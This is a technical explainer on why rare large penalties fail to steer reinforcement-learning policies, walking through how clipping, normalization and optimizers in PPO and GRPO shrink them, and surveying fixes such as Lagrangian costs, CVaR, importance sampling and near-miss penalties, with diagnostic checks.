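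*Training nGPT* (2026) limits each gradient coordinate before it enters the moving averages, according to how much it would raise v in one step. If v may at most double and β₂ is 0.999, a coordinate can't exceed about 32 times its usual size. This limit is much looser than a fixed cap of 0.5, but it would still cut an isolated 100-fold spike by two thirds. *Adam on Local Time* (2024) instead resets Adam's step counter for each new PPO batch while keeping m and v. The correction for early steps then applies again, so a sudden jump in gradient size gives a first step of about one learning rate instead of 3.16.

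### Heavy-tailed gradients in PPO

How much PPO's limits matter depends on how common extreme gradients are. Garg, Zhanson and colleagues measured this in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021), using eight simulated robotics tasks. Their main measure was kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest. To see the raw gradients, they trained a version of PPO without ratio clipping, gradient clipping or the similar clip that PPO code applies to the critic.

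Garg and colleagues began by examining the first gradient step on each batch, when every ratio is 1. The gradients became more heavy-tailed as training went on. When the researchers divided each gradient by its advantage, the heavy tail disappeared, so the advantages were causing it. The extreme advantages were mainly negative. Garg and colleagues attribute this to a critic that overestimates the value of certain actions, which makes their outcomes look much worse than expected.

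On later steps over the same batch, the ratios also made the gradients heavier-tailed, more so for the policy than for the critic. If the new policy spreads its actions a little more widely than the old one, an action far from the centre can have an enormous ratio. Without clipping, training for 20 or 30 passes per batch instead of 10 made the tails heavier, and the agents earned less reward.

Ratio clipping and the critic's clipping counteracted the heavy tail in the gradients that came from repeated passes, but they did not limit the extreme advantages. Garg and colleagues then capped the negative advantages directly, with a threshold tuned for each task, and performance improved on five of the eight tasks.

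This is fair evidence that extreme negative advantages can slow learning on ordinary robot tasks. But a cap, like compressing rewards, makes sense only if the outliers are errors, and in the shortcut case the one extreme advantage is real.

Their robust alternative has the same weakness. It applies the earlier idea of a median of block averages to gradients, taking the point with the smallest total distance to the block averages. With this in place of all three clips, their agents did better than the unclipped version on seven of the eight tasks and came close to standard PPO. If the shortcut batch is split into 11 blocks, the number that the theorem they rely on gives for a 5% chance of failure, a single penalty affects only one block. The other ten averages still point towards the shortcut, and so does the median of all 11, however large M is.

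The theorem isn't wrong about this case. It promises an error of at most about

√(variance × ln(1/δ) / n) = √(125,000 × 3 / 2,048) ≈ 13.5

up to a constant factor, where δ is the chance of failure. The true gradient is −2.25, so an estimate of +0.25 is well within the promised accuracy and still has the wrong sign.

### What clipping does in language-model training

Ratio clipping often has no effect in language-model training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that the old and new probabilities are equal until the policy changes, so clipping does nothing when a trainer takes only one gradient step per batch. With several steps per batch, clipping still affects few tokens. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the share is usually below 1% in GRPO training, and it never exceeded 0.2% when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

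Clipping can matter even if it rarely acts. Chen and colleagues trained another model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, without clipping, and its accuracy on a set of math problems rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150 the gradients exploded and accuracy dropped sharply. A run with clipping improved without such a collapse. The rewards in these experiments were coin flips unrelated to the answers, so the explosion didn't come from a rare penalty. Removing the clip also wasn't always harmful, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved more without it. The experiments support keeping the clip as protection against occasional runaway updates.

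When the average clipping rate is below 1%, ratio clipping probably removes little of a penalty's signal on common tokens. But *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that ratios vary more for low-probability tokens, so clipping affects them most. These include the tokens of a bad answer that the model has mostly learned to avoid. In the same work, a tighter lower clipping limit removed the most divergent updates from penalized tokens, but training still collapsed.

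Loosening the lower limit would let a penalty push further, but it would also reduce entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that the lower limit keeps entropy up by stopping the decline of penalized tokens, while the upper limit brings it down by stopping the rise of rewarded tokens. To check this under a realistic optimizer, they copied a model together with its Adam averages and changed only the clipping in the next update. Entropy moved in the predicted directions.

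They also removed each limit in full training runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on math problems, with three runs per setting:

| Setting | Solved in at least one of 32 attempts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 20% | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No lower limit | 50.2% | 35.6% |
| No upper limit | 58.5% | 38.2% |

Removing the lower limit may do little harm, since the resulting drop is no larger than the variation between runs. But none of the tasks had a rare disaster, and the results don't show whether the model would have learned anything useful from the penalties that the limit otherwise clips.

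A clipping limit meant for a different kind of ratio can do more damage than a poorly tuned one. GSPO uses ratios of whole-answer probabilities, averaged over answer length, and these stay very close to 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that GSPO's published limits are about a thousand times tighter than PPO's. With the usual 20% limit, the clip almost never acts on GSPO's ratios. If the code omits the length averaging, the ratios become so extreme that the clip acts on nearly every answer and the gradient vanishes, including the gradient from penalties.

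Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, remove the regions of zero gradient altogether. They replace the clip with a quadratic cost on moving away from the old policy, and report similar benchmark results with a longer period of stable training. Whether such a change lets a larger penalty move the policy further depends on how the cost scales. If the objective for a sample is ρA − k(ρ − 1)², its maximum is at

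ρ = 1 + A/(2k)

With a fixed k, doubling the penalty doubles the distance. If k grows in proportion to the size of A, the policy stops at the same ratio for every M, as it does with the clip.

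## Changing the training so that the penalty counts

A penalty can fail to influence the policy because some step shrinks it, because batches seldom contain it, or because its gradient is too noisy. Several changes to the training can help, but each fixes only some of these problems.

| Change | Restores lost size | Reduces rarity and noise | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate cost with its own weight | Yes, if the weight comes after normalization | No | A second critic and a weight to set |
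| Training on the worst returns | Yes, by giving the penalty more weight | No | Too much caution |
| Causing failures more often, then reweighting | No | Yes | A simulator and a known penalty probability |
| Charging for near misses | Partly, because the charges are smaller | Yes | Near misses may be a poor guide to disasters |

### A separate cost and a multiplier

A designer can record the penalty as a separate number, called a cost, instead of subtracting it from the reward, and set a limit d on its expected total. The agent then maximizes its expected return J_R while keeping its expected cost J_C at or below d. A second critic learns the expected cost the same way the reward critic learns the expected reward, so the reward critic never has to fit a target of −100,000.

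A common way to enforce the limit is a Lagrangian method, which gives the cost an adjustable weight λ, called a multiplier. The policy is trained to increase

J_R − λ(J_C − d)

and after each batch the algorithm raises λ if the cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost is under it. PPO with such a multiplier is known as PPO-Lagrangian.

In the shortcut case, let a disaster have a reward of 0 and a cost of 1. The shortcut is then worth 0.9999 − 0.0001λ, which falls below zero when λ passes 9,999. This is the break-even penalty from before, so the multiplier acts as the penalty size. The designer now chooses an acceptable rate of disasters instead of guessing that size. With a limit of one disaster per 100,000 episodes, for example, the agent can take the shortcut 10% of the time.

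The units of the cost affect how fast the multiplier λ can rise. If the agent always takes the shortcut, its expected cost exceeds that limit by 0.00009. At a multiplier learning rate of 0.001, λ would need about 111 billion updates to reach 9,999. If the designer records each disaster as a cost of 100,000 and scales the limit to match, λ only has to reach 0.1, which takes about 11 updates on average. In practice, λ would jump by about 0.05 whenever a batch contained a disaster and fall slowly in between.

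*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis, warns that when an agent takes a long time to discover how to satisfy a constraint, the multiplier can also grow so large that policy updates become unstable. It proposes making the weights on the reward and the costs sum to 1. If each disaster had a cost of 1 and the cost weight were 9,999 times the reward weight, the reward weight would be only 0.0001.

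*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways to control the cost. PID Lagrangian methods also react to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing, which reduces overshoot and oscillation. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) limits how far each update can move the policy, and within that limit it bounds both the loss of performance and the constraint violation, without using a slowly adjusting multiplier.

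None of these methods makes the cost easier to estimate. Nine batches in ten contain no disaster, and on those batches an algorithm that measured the cost from the current batch would treat the constraint as satisfied and only maximize reward. A cost critic needs as much data as the reward critic did. It would take about 1/p, or 10,000, shortcuts on average to see one disaster, and 90,000 to estimate the rate to within a third. To be 95% confident that a fixed policy meets a limit of 1 disaster in 100,000 episodes, a team would need about 300,000 episodes without a disaster.

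### Normalizing before or after combining

The multiplier can also be lost in normalization. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analyze this problem for GRPO. The simplest code computes reward minus λ times cost for each answer and then normalizes the totals within the group. Girgis and colleagues show that this is the same as normalizing the reward and cost separately and then combining them with altered weights:

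effective cost weight = λ × σ_cost / σ_total

effective reward weight = σ_reward / σ_total

Suppose half of a group of eight answers took the shortcut and one of those ended in disaster, with a cost of 1. The cost's standard deviation is 0.33 and the reward's is about 0.5. With the multiplier λ at 100, the total's standard deviation is about 33, so the effective weights are about 1 for the cost and 0.015 for the reward. Raising λ to 1,000 leaves the cost weight at 1 and cuts the reward weight to 0.0015. A larger multiplier therefore fails in the same way as subtracting a larger safety penalty from a quality score, and it also weakens any other constraints.

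In the shortcut case, the effective penalty stays at about 1.4 however large the multiplier λ becomes. The agent keeps taking the shortcut, so the cost stays above the limit and λ rises indefinitely without changing the policy's direction.

Girgis and colleagues instead normalize each signal separately and then apply the multipliers. This preserves the multipliers' effect, as it did for the weight on the safety penalty, but they point out that it does not exactly preserve the original trade-off. In the shortcut case, λ has to exceed about 7,000 with groups of eight and about 455 when the normalization covers a batch of 2,048, compared with 9,999 for raw costs. A fixed weight would therefore need retuning whenever the group size changed. A learned multiplier can adjust automatically because it keeps rising until the cost is low enough.

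A second normalization can undo this fix. *GDPO* (2026) normalizes each reward separately within its group, adds the results, and then normalizes the sums over the whole batch so that their scale does not grow as designers add rewards. In a batch of 1,024 answers with a single failure, increasing the penalty's weight would push the failure's final advantage no lower than about −30. The multiplier therefore has to come after the last normalization that depends on the batch.

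Combining the signals before normalizing them also hides an answer's particular strengths and weaknesses. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that answers with the same weighted total receive the same advantage under ordinary GRPO, even if their separate scores differ. An otherwise excellent answer with a serious fault can therefore receive the same advantage as a dull answer without one. Normalizing each signal separately usually gives the two answers different advantages.

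Girgis and colleagues tested their method in a small grid world, on a driving benchmark and on math problems. They report that it kept to the constraints better, with equal or better task performance. In the grid world, 20% of the squares were lava and the limit on stepping into it was 1%, so violations were common early in training. The experiment therefore does not test the method on violations that are absent from most batches.

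### Training on the worst returns

Gao and colleagues object that limiting the expected cost still allows frequent violations, because an acceptable average can hide a bad tail. A risk-averse agent can instead maximize its conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst fraction a of episodes. If η is the return that separates this fraction from the rest and G is an episode's return, the gradient is

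(1/a) × E[ (G − η) × gradient of log-probability, for episodes with G below η ]

Episodes with returns above η contribute nothing to the gradient. With a = 1%, only about 20 episodes in a batch of 2,048 are in the worst fraction. When bad outcomes vary in size, estimating the gradient from so few episodes makes it much noisier than an ordinary one.

The shortcut case is unusual because all of its bad outcomes are the same. In a batch without a penalty, the worst 1% are safe actions with a return of 0. η is also 0, so the gradient is zero instead of the usual +0.25 towards the shortcut. This removes the drift towards the shortcut, but the agent still can't learn to avoid it until a batch contains a penalty. A batch with one penalty gives a gradient of about −2,440. The average gradient is −250, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.32, hardly better than the 0.29 for ordinary training.

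Removing that drift also prevents batch normalization from reversing the average update, because batches without a penalty have no gradient to enlarge. This works only if every safe action earns exactly 0. In most real tasks, the worst 1% of a batch without a disaster would be ordinary mishaps, and the agent would learn to avoid those.

A CVaR objective also changes which risks are worth taking. If an agent always takes the shortcut, the worst 1% of its outcomes contain one disaster for every 99 ordinary rewards of +1. The average of that 1% is negative for any penalty above 99, whereas the average of all outcomes is negative only for penalties above 9,999. For penalties between those values, the shortcut has a negative CVaR even though its average reward is positive.

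Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply CVaR to language models in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. A second network predicts the threshold η for each prompt and each value of a, and the model trains on values of a from 0.1 to 0.9. The user can then choose how cautious the model should be without retraining it. On a 70-million-parameter model, the version they preferred added about 1% more parameters and 8% more training time, and it performed nearly as well as separate models trained for each value of a.

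Even their smallest fraction, 10%, is a thousand times the shortcut's rate of disaster. A much smaller fraction would not help unless the batch grew too. With a = 1 in 10,000, the worst fraction of a 2,048-episode batch would contain only 0.2 episodes on average, so the estimate would depend on the single worst episode.

### Extrapolating the tail

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate losses too rare for the batch. It shows that, for many distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, for which

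P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ determines how heavy the tail is. An algorithm can fit these two numbers to losses that are large but not extreme, then calculate the average of the worst fraction a:

average loss ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × (1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ)

where s is the share of losses above u divided by a. If 10% of losses exceed u and a is 0.1%, the fit uses a hundred times as many losses as a direct average would.

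Davar and colleagues tested their method, POTPG, on simulated costs drawn from this distribution. With 2,000 costs per update and a worst fraction of 0.2%, the direct average used only four of them. Over 50 runs, POTPG approached the best policy faster than the direct average did, especially when the tail was heavy. This was the most favourable test possible for POTPG, because the costs had exactly the shape it assumes.

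The second test was a financial problem in which the policy's one parameter was the share of a certain risk to hedge. POTPG again had much smaller errors than the direct average, and its advantage was larger with 1,000 simulated paths than with 10,000. Neither method reached the true best value of about 0.6. POTPG also has to simulate a fresh set of episodes for each parameter to estimate a gradient, so it cannot train a neural network with millions of parameters.

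*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same idea in a neural-network critic. Its agent, EVAC, learns the distribution of returns for each action and replaces the worst 4% with a fitted Pareto tail. The simulated robots in its experiments had a 5% chance of a penalty of 30 or 50 whenever they moved too fast or leaned too far. The table compares EVAC with D-SAC, which learns the distribution without a fitted tail. Each result averages five trained agents.

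| Robot | Agent | Time in the risky region | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | D-SAC | 27.4% | 1,522 |
| HalfCheetah | EVAC | 2.9% | 1,502 |
| Hopper | D-SAC | 50.5% | 374 |
| Hopper | EVAC | 3.7% | 257 |
| Walker2d | D-SAC | 20.2% | 588 |
| Walker2d | EVAC | 3.0% | 173 |

EVAC stayed out of the risky region far more reliably than D-SAC. Its reward was almost as high on HalfCheetah but about 30% lower on Hopper and 70% lower on Walker2d, although D-SAC's rewards on those two robots varied widely between agents. The penalties were 500 times as common as the shortcut's, so an agent that regularly entered the risky region would have received many of them.

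Gao and colleagues' method, EVO, limits a high quantile of the total cost instead of its average. It fits the tail of the cost distribution to episodes whose cost exceeds the average, replays the most extreme episodes more often, and reuses older ones with corrected weights. They prove that EVO is less likely to violate the constraint than methods that limit the expected cost, and they report far fewer violations during training, with competitive rewards.

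This method does not suit the shortcut case. A constraint on the 99.9% quantile would be satisfied even if the agent always took the shortcut, because a disaster occurs only 0.01% of the time. The disaster affects only quantiles beyond 99.99%. As before, there are also no intermediate costs to extrapolate from.

A forecast from a smooth tail can also be wrong if a different kind of event causes the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined forecasts that extend a straight line through a model's highest risk scores. For real user prompts marked as toxic, they based the score on the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They show that such underestimates arise whenever the evaluation prompts lack a rare, risky kind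 of prompt that occurs in deployment.

### Causing failures more often

If the agent trains in a simulator, the designer can make failures more common and correct for the change. This is called importance sampling. Suppose the simulator raises the probability of the penalty from p to p′. The algorithm then multiplies the update from each penalty by p/p′, and the update from each ordinary shortcut by (1 − p)/(1 − p′). For an action taken n times, the penalty's share of the gradient has

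mean = p′ × (p/p′) × (−M) = −pM

standard deviation ≈ (p/p′) × M × √(p′/n) = pM / √(np′)

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ √(np′)

as long as p′ is small. The mean is the same as before, but the ratio now depends on p′ instead of p. In the shortcut case, raising the rate to 1 in 100 lifts the ratio for the penalty's share from 0.32 to about 3.2. Ordinary training would need a hundred times as many episodes to match this. The correction also turns each −100,000 into an update of −1,000, and only about one batch in 30,000 contains no penalty.

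The variance is lowest when the simulator produces each outcome in proportion to its true probability times the size of its contribution to the gradient. For the shortcut, this means the simulator should produce a disaster about 65% of the time. The ratio for the whole gradient is then about 19, compared with 2.9 when it produces one 1% of the time.

Clipping and normalization still distort the penalty when training uses importance sampling. If a wrapper clips the −100,000 to −10, the effective penalty is still only 10, because importance sampling preserves the average of the clipped rewards. Normalizing advantages in minibatches of 64 still reverses the average update, as it did for an unweighted penalty of 1,000 that occurred once in 100 shortcuts.

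The correction also requires knowing the true p. If the designer underestimates p by a factor of ten, the weighted penalty shrinks tenfold and the shortcut almost exactly breaks even. Davar and colleagues add that the designer must know which changes to the simulator would make failures more likely, which may be unclear in a complex system such as a large portfolio of unusual financial options.

In *Replay For Safety*, Szlak and Shamir (2021) deliberately leave out the correction. Their agent replays experiences more often from actions whose rewards vary a lot, and picks the worst of those experiences seen so far. They prove that Q-learning, the value-learning rule behind DQN, still converges if the replay probabilities settle to fixed values. It learns the values of an altered environment in which bad outcomes are more common. In two grid worlds, the agent learned safer policies.

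If replay made penalties 1% of the shortcut's updates, the agent would value the shortcut at about −999 instead of −9.0. It would reject the shortcut for any penalty above 99, the same break-even point as for CVaR over the worst 1%, because both methods make the penalty count a hundred times as much. Replay also needs at least one real penalty to repeat. Even with this replay, an agent that clipped its TD errors at 1 would value the shortcut at +0.99.

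### Searching for bad answers

In a language model, the bad outcome is often the answer itself, so a trainer can find more failures by sampling different answers. This would not work for the shortcut, because the disaster happens by chance after the agent has chosen. Sampling the shortcut more often would produce more disasters, but the chance of disaster each time would still be 1 in 10,000.

Zhao and colleagues designed RePULSe for this purpose. It is the method that kept reducing the probability of bad outputs in their small DistilGPT2 experiment after PPO and REINFORCE had stalled. RePULSe trains a second language model to produce answers that are both bad and reasonably likely under the main model. Its target gives an answer with reward r a probability proportional to

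(probability under the main model) × e^(−βr)

where a larger β puts more emphasis on the worst answers. The second model only approximates this target, so the trainer weights its samples to correct for the difference. Each update then combines ordinary reinforcement learning with a term that lowers the probability of the bad answers. The strength of that term is a separate setting, so it does not fade as bad answers become rarer. A larger penalty affects which answers the second model looks for more than how strongly the main model moves away from them.

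Zhao and colleagues also tested RePULSe on models with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, using 20,000 prompts that included both ordinary requests and attempts to provoke bad answers. They counted an answer as bad if a learned reward model scored it below a threshold, and chose the threshold so that most such answers were egregious. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average return and the frequency of bad answers, but on the smaller model it did so only where bad answers were already rare. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack with automatically generated text, but this test used only ten prompts.

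RePULSe samples from two models at each step, which roughly doubles the computation. Zhao and colleagues gave each method the same number of samples to make the comparison fair, so RePULSe's main model received half as many updates. This worked when the main model was close to its final performance. With a weaker penalty for departing from the original model, training took longer to settle, and RePULSe after two passes through the prompts did far worse than ordinary methods after four.

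The search may also become harder as models improve, because if the original model almost never gives a bad answer, the second model has few examples to learn from. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the second model is in some sense trained to be harmful and could cause damage if someone leaked or stole it.

### Charging for near misses

A designer without a simulator may be able to penalize a warning sign that occurs more often than the disaster. Suppose that one shortcut in 100 leads to a near miss, and one near miss in 100 becomes a disaster. A penalty of 1,000 for each near miss reduces the expected reward by the same 10 per shortcut as the original penalty. The signal-to-noise ratio for this penalty is about 3.2, as with importance sampling at the same rate, and the agent experiences far fewer disasters while it learns.

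The grid world of Girgis and colleagues had a penalty of this kind. The agent's battery drained as it moved, and the penalty applied whenever the charge was below 10%, before the battery was empty. Such a penalty would also have suited the robots in EVAC's experiments. A designer who knew which region was risky could replace the 5% chance of a penalty of 50 with a fixed penalty of 2.5 per step, which has the same average and no randomness.

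Graded scores can provide a signal even when no failure occurs. Zhao and colleagues briefly tried directing RePULSe's second model only towards answers below a fixed reward threshold, and this performed worse. They suspect this is because the second model may have nothing to learn from in a batch without such answers, whereas a graded target always favours the worst answers available.

For language models, the score can be the probability of a bad response, which a trainer can sometimes calculate without waiting for it to occur. Schwarzer and Niekum used such a score in a game where the model had to keep a password secret. Their training made scores on a small set of prompts better at forecasting the worst scores on a larger set. It reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that simply lowered the risk. Both methods reduced the worst-case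 risk by about the same amount.

A penalty for near misses understates the shortcut's expected harm if some disasters happen without a visible near miss first. In the example, the agent would go back to taking the shortcut if fewer than about one disaster in ten began with a visible near miss. An agent may also find a way to avoid the warning sign without avoiding the disaster, such as driving where the proximity sensor does not work. Keeping a penalty for the disaster itself gives the trainer some chance of correcting this, but the agent still receives that penalty only rarely.

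### The price of caution

EVAC's lower rewards on Hopper and Walker2d support a general objection to heavier penalties. Zhao and colleagues say that changing the reward or loss to punish bad outcomes more severely usually lowers average performance, and that earlier work on risk-averse agents found the same. Szlak and Shamir cite research in which preparing for the worst case made agents so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good.

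But the loss is not inevitable. EVAC also controlled a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without crossing hazardous areas. With one large hazard in the way, the robot could still reach its goal without entering it. EVAC never entered the hazard and earned an average reward of 5.71, while D-SAC entered it 10.9% of the time and earned 5.21.

Liu and colleagues also got mixed results with language models. They trained some models on the worst 10% of answers and others on the worst 90%, then measured average scores (higher is better) over the worst 20% and the worst 80%.

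| Task | Trained on the worst | Score on the worst 20% | Score on the worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers | 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Avoiding harmful answers | 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Positive film reviews | 10% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Positive film reviews | 90% | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxic text | 10% | −0.105 | −0.086 |
| Avoiding toxic text | 90% | −0.292 | −0.094 |

Training on the smaller fraction greatly improved the worst answers on all three tasks. Only the film review task scored worse on the broader measure, by 0.10, which is less than the variation between runs. However, the scores for harmful and toxic text don't measure helpfulness, so a model could do well on them with safe but useless answers.

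A penalty is meant to make the agent give up some reward. An agent that avoids the shortcut gives up an almost certain +1, which is the right choice if the true penalty is 100,000. Caution becomes excessive when the training makes the agent reject risks that the designer would accept. CVaR and unweighted replay can both cause this by lowering the break-even penalty from 9,999 to 99. Importance sampling with the correct weights helps the agent learn about the disaster sooner but leaves the break-even penalty at 9,999, so the agent doesn't become more averse to the disaster.

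## Checking whether a penalty reaches the policy

An agent's average score doesn't show whether any of these changes worked, because an agent that always takes the shortcut usually outscores one that avoids it. Four checks on the training run can show where a penalty gets lost. Separate tests can then estimate how often the finished policy fails.

### Count the expected penalties

The first step is to calculate the expected number of penalties in a batch, which is the number of times the agent takes the risky action multiplied by the probability of a penalty. In the shortcut case, this gives 0.1024 penalties per batch of 2,048. The same calculation is needed for every smaller unit that the code normalizes. A minibatch of 64 contains 0.0032 penalties on average, and a group of eight answers contains 0.0004.

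If batches contain well below one penalty on average, the gradient is too noisy to follow even if the code preserves the penalty perfectly. About 9 penalties per batch give the penalty's contribution to the gradient a signal-to-noise ratio of 3. If the code normalizes advantages, each set of samples normalized together needs at least about five penalties for the average update to point in the right direction.

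If a whole run is expected to include k penalties, the chance that it includes none is about e^(−k). A run of 20 batches in the shortcut case therefore has about a 13% chance of never including the disaster. The expected number can change as the policy changes, so the calculation needs to be repeated during training.

### Log the penalty at each step

The next step is to log one penalized sample as it moves through the code. The log should include the raw reward, the wrapper's output, the critic target, and the advantage before and after normalization. It should also show whether ratio clipping removed the sample's gradient on each pass, and the gradient norm before and after the cap.

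Comparing the penalty with the ordinary rewards in the same batch can hide the effect of normalization. After whole-batch normalization, the shortcut's penalty is −45.2 and the gap between an ordinary shortcut and a safe action is 0.00045, so the penalty is still about 100,000 times the gap, as it was before normalization. But nine in ten batches contain no penalty, and in those the gap is 2.0. Dividing 45.2 by 2.0 gives about 23, close to the effective penalty of 24 for this kind of normalization. The log should therefore also include ordinary samples from penalty-free batches.

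The spread of the other advantages in the penalized batch shows what the penalty does to everything else the agent could learn from it. Li and colleagues propose a measure of this contrast that anyone can compute from a saved batch:

C = √(average of (Aᵢ − Aⱼ)² over all pairs of other samples)

This is √2 times their sample standard deviation. In the shortcut case, C is 1.41 without a penalty and 0.0003 with one.

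The penalty's size should be compared with the spread of rewards within the unit that the code normalizes. In the saved rewards that Li and colleagues altered, the standard deviation was 1.165 overall but typically only 0.165 within a group. A shift of four overall standard deviations was about 28 times a typical group's standard deviation, so one altered reward removed most of the contrast.

If the penalty is small when it leaves the wrapper, the wrapper is shrinking it. If the penalty enters the advantage calculation at full size but the contrast between penalized and other actions then shrinks sharply, the cause is normalization. If both the penalty and the contrast stay large, the remaining possible causes are the limits on the update and the rarity of the penalty.

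### Multiply the penalty by ten

The third check is to retrain with a penalty ten times as large and compare the probability that each policy gives to the risky action. If the probability is unchanged, some step may be erasing the penalty's size, or the penalty may never have occurred. Counting the penalties in the log distinguishes these two cases.

| Policies before and after the increase | Penalties in the log | Likely explanation |
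|---|---|---|
| Both take the shortcut | None | The agent never sampled the penalty |
| Both take the shortcut | Many | Some step erases the penalty's size |
| Both avoid the shortcut | Any number | The original penalty was already large enough, or something else discourages the shortcut |
| Only the second avoids it | Many | The size gets through, but the original penalty was too small or lost too much of it |

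If the code is deterministic and both runs use the same random seed, they are identical until the first penalty. If they stay identical after it, a fixed clip is removing the difference completely. Normalization would leave tiny differences that can grow over a long run, so it takes several seeds to judge whether the final policies differ consistently.

If the log contains no penalties, a simulator can make them more common for both runs. But passing the test at the higher rate doesn't guarantee passing at the original rate. For example, whole-batch normalization moves the agent away from the shortcut when a penalty of 1,000 comes once in 100 shortcuts, but towards it when a penalty of 100,000 comes once in 10,000.

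### Insert one penalty into a saved batch

The last check inserts a penalty by hand, so it doesn't depend on one occurring by chance. You first save a batch with its raw rewards, along with the policy, the critic, the optimizer's averages, the running reward statistics and the random seed. You then run the complete update on the original batch, restore everything, change one ordinary shortcut's reward from +1 to −100,000, and run the update again. The change has to go into the raw reward, because a later change would bypass the wrapper.

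Comparing the probability that the policy takes the shortcut after each update shows whether the penalty has reached the policy. If the policy is a neural network, comparing its behavior in unrelated states can also show what else the penalty changed.

A penalized batch has to push the policy in the right direction and hard enough to outweigh the clean batches, which contain no penalty. If a fraction f of batches contain a penalty, each one has to push more than (1 − f)/f times as hard as a clean batch pushes the opposite way. In the shortcut case f is 9.7%, so the factor is about 9.3. A full-size penalty is well above this threshold, at 97 times the push of a clean batch, but capping the gradient at 0.5 reduces it to only twice the push, which is too weak.

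If the penalty fails this test, switch off one operation at a time and repeat. This finds the cause when only one operation is responsible, but a typical PPO setup has more than one. Assume that it divides rewards by a settled running standard deviation of 707, clips them at ±10, normalizes advantages in minibatches of 64, caps the joint gradient of policy and critic at 0.5 and then uses Adam. The average gradient that enters Adam is then:

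| Setup | Average gradient | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on | +0.50 | Wrong |
| Reward clip off | +0.50 | Wrong |
| Advantage normalization off | +0.0001 | Wrong |
| Both off | −0.0004 | Right |

Someone who changed only one operation at a time would conclude that neither mattered. It is safer to also start with a bare update and add operations until the update changes direction.

The final change in the policy also needs checking, because Adam's steps don't simply follow the average gradient when large gradients are rare. With everything on and a learning rate of 0.0003, ten passes over a batch without penalties raise θ by about 0.096, which takes the shortcut's probability from 50% to 52.4%. Adding one penalty to the same batch still raises θ by about 0.093, so the agent moves almost as far towards the shortcut as it does without the penalty.

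A test of a single update also misses delayed effects. The penalty may change the critic first and the policy only later, so the test should continue through several more saved batches.

### The shortcut case, one operation at a time

The table shows the results for the shortcut case. A negative value means a push away from the shortcut, which is the right direction. Values are average gradients at θ = 0 unless the row gives another unit, so rows can be compared by sign but often not by size. The third column repeats the tenfold test.

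| Operation on its own | Push at M = 100,000 | Push at M = 1,000,000 | Direction at M = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.25 | −24.8 | Right |
| Rewards clipped to ±1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | Wrong |
| Rewards divided by running standard deviation, then clipped to ±10 | +0.0001 | −0.0002 | Wrong |
| TD errors clipped to ±1 in DQN (value of shortcut minus safe action) | +0.9999 | +0.9999 | Wrong |
| Advantages normalized in minibatches of 64 | +0.50 | +0.50 | Wrong |
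| Advantages normalized over the whole batch | +0.45 | +0.45 | Wrong |
| Advantages divided by a fixed 707 | −0.0032 | −0.035 | Right |
| GRPO, groups of eight | +0.46 | +0.46 | Wrong |
| Dr. GRPO, groups of eight | −1.97 | −21.7 | Right |
| Ratio clipping at 20% (change in log-probability per batch) | +0.14 | +0.14 | Wrong |
| Gradient capped at 0.5 | +0.18 | +0.18 | Wrong |
| Adam (learning rates per step) | −0.28 | −0.30 | Right |
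| Typical PPO setup, before Adam | +0.50 | +0.50 | Wrong |

The row for ratio clipping assumes that every batch moves the policy exactly to the edge of the allowed band.

Among the rows where the push has the wrong direction, a larger penalty changes the push only for the running standard deviation. A push that hardly changes with the size of the penalty isn't always a fault, because with Adam it already has the right sign.

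### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the team has fixed the training and the new policy goes through its tests without a disaster. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that N independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, which deals with adverse events in small medical studies, gives the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/N) at 95% confidence. For more than about 30 trials this is close to

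p ≤ 3/N

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 trials with no failures, about 47,000 with one failure, or about 63,000 with two. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the exact limit to trained agents and finds that about 45 episodes with no failures are enough to show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. The required number grows quickly when the observed failure rate is close to the threshold being tested.

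Each use of the shortcut counts as one trial, so an agent that takes it 1% of the time would need 3 million episodes to produce 30,000 trials. Even then, a disaster rate just below 1 in 10,000 would not justify taking the shortcut, which is worthwhile only when disasters are rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

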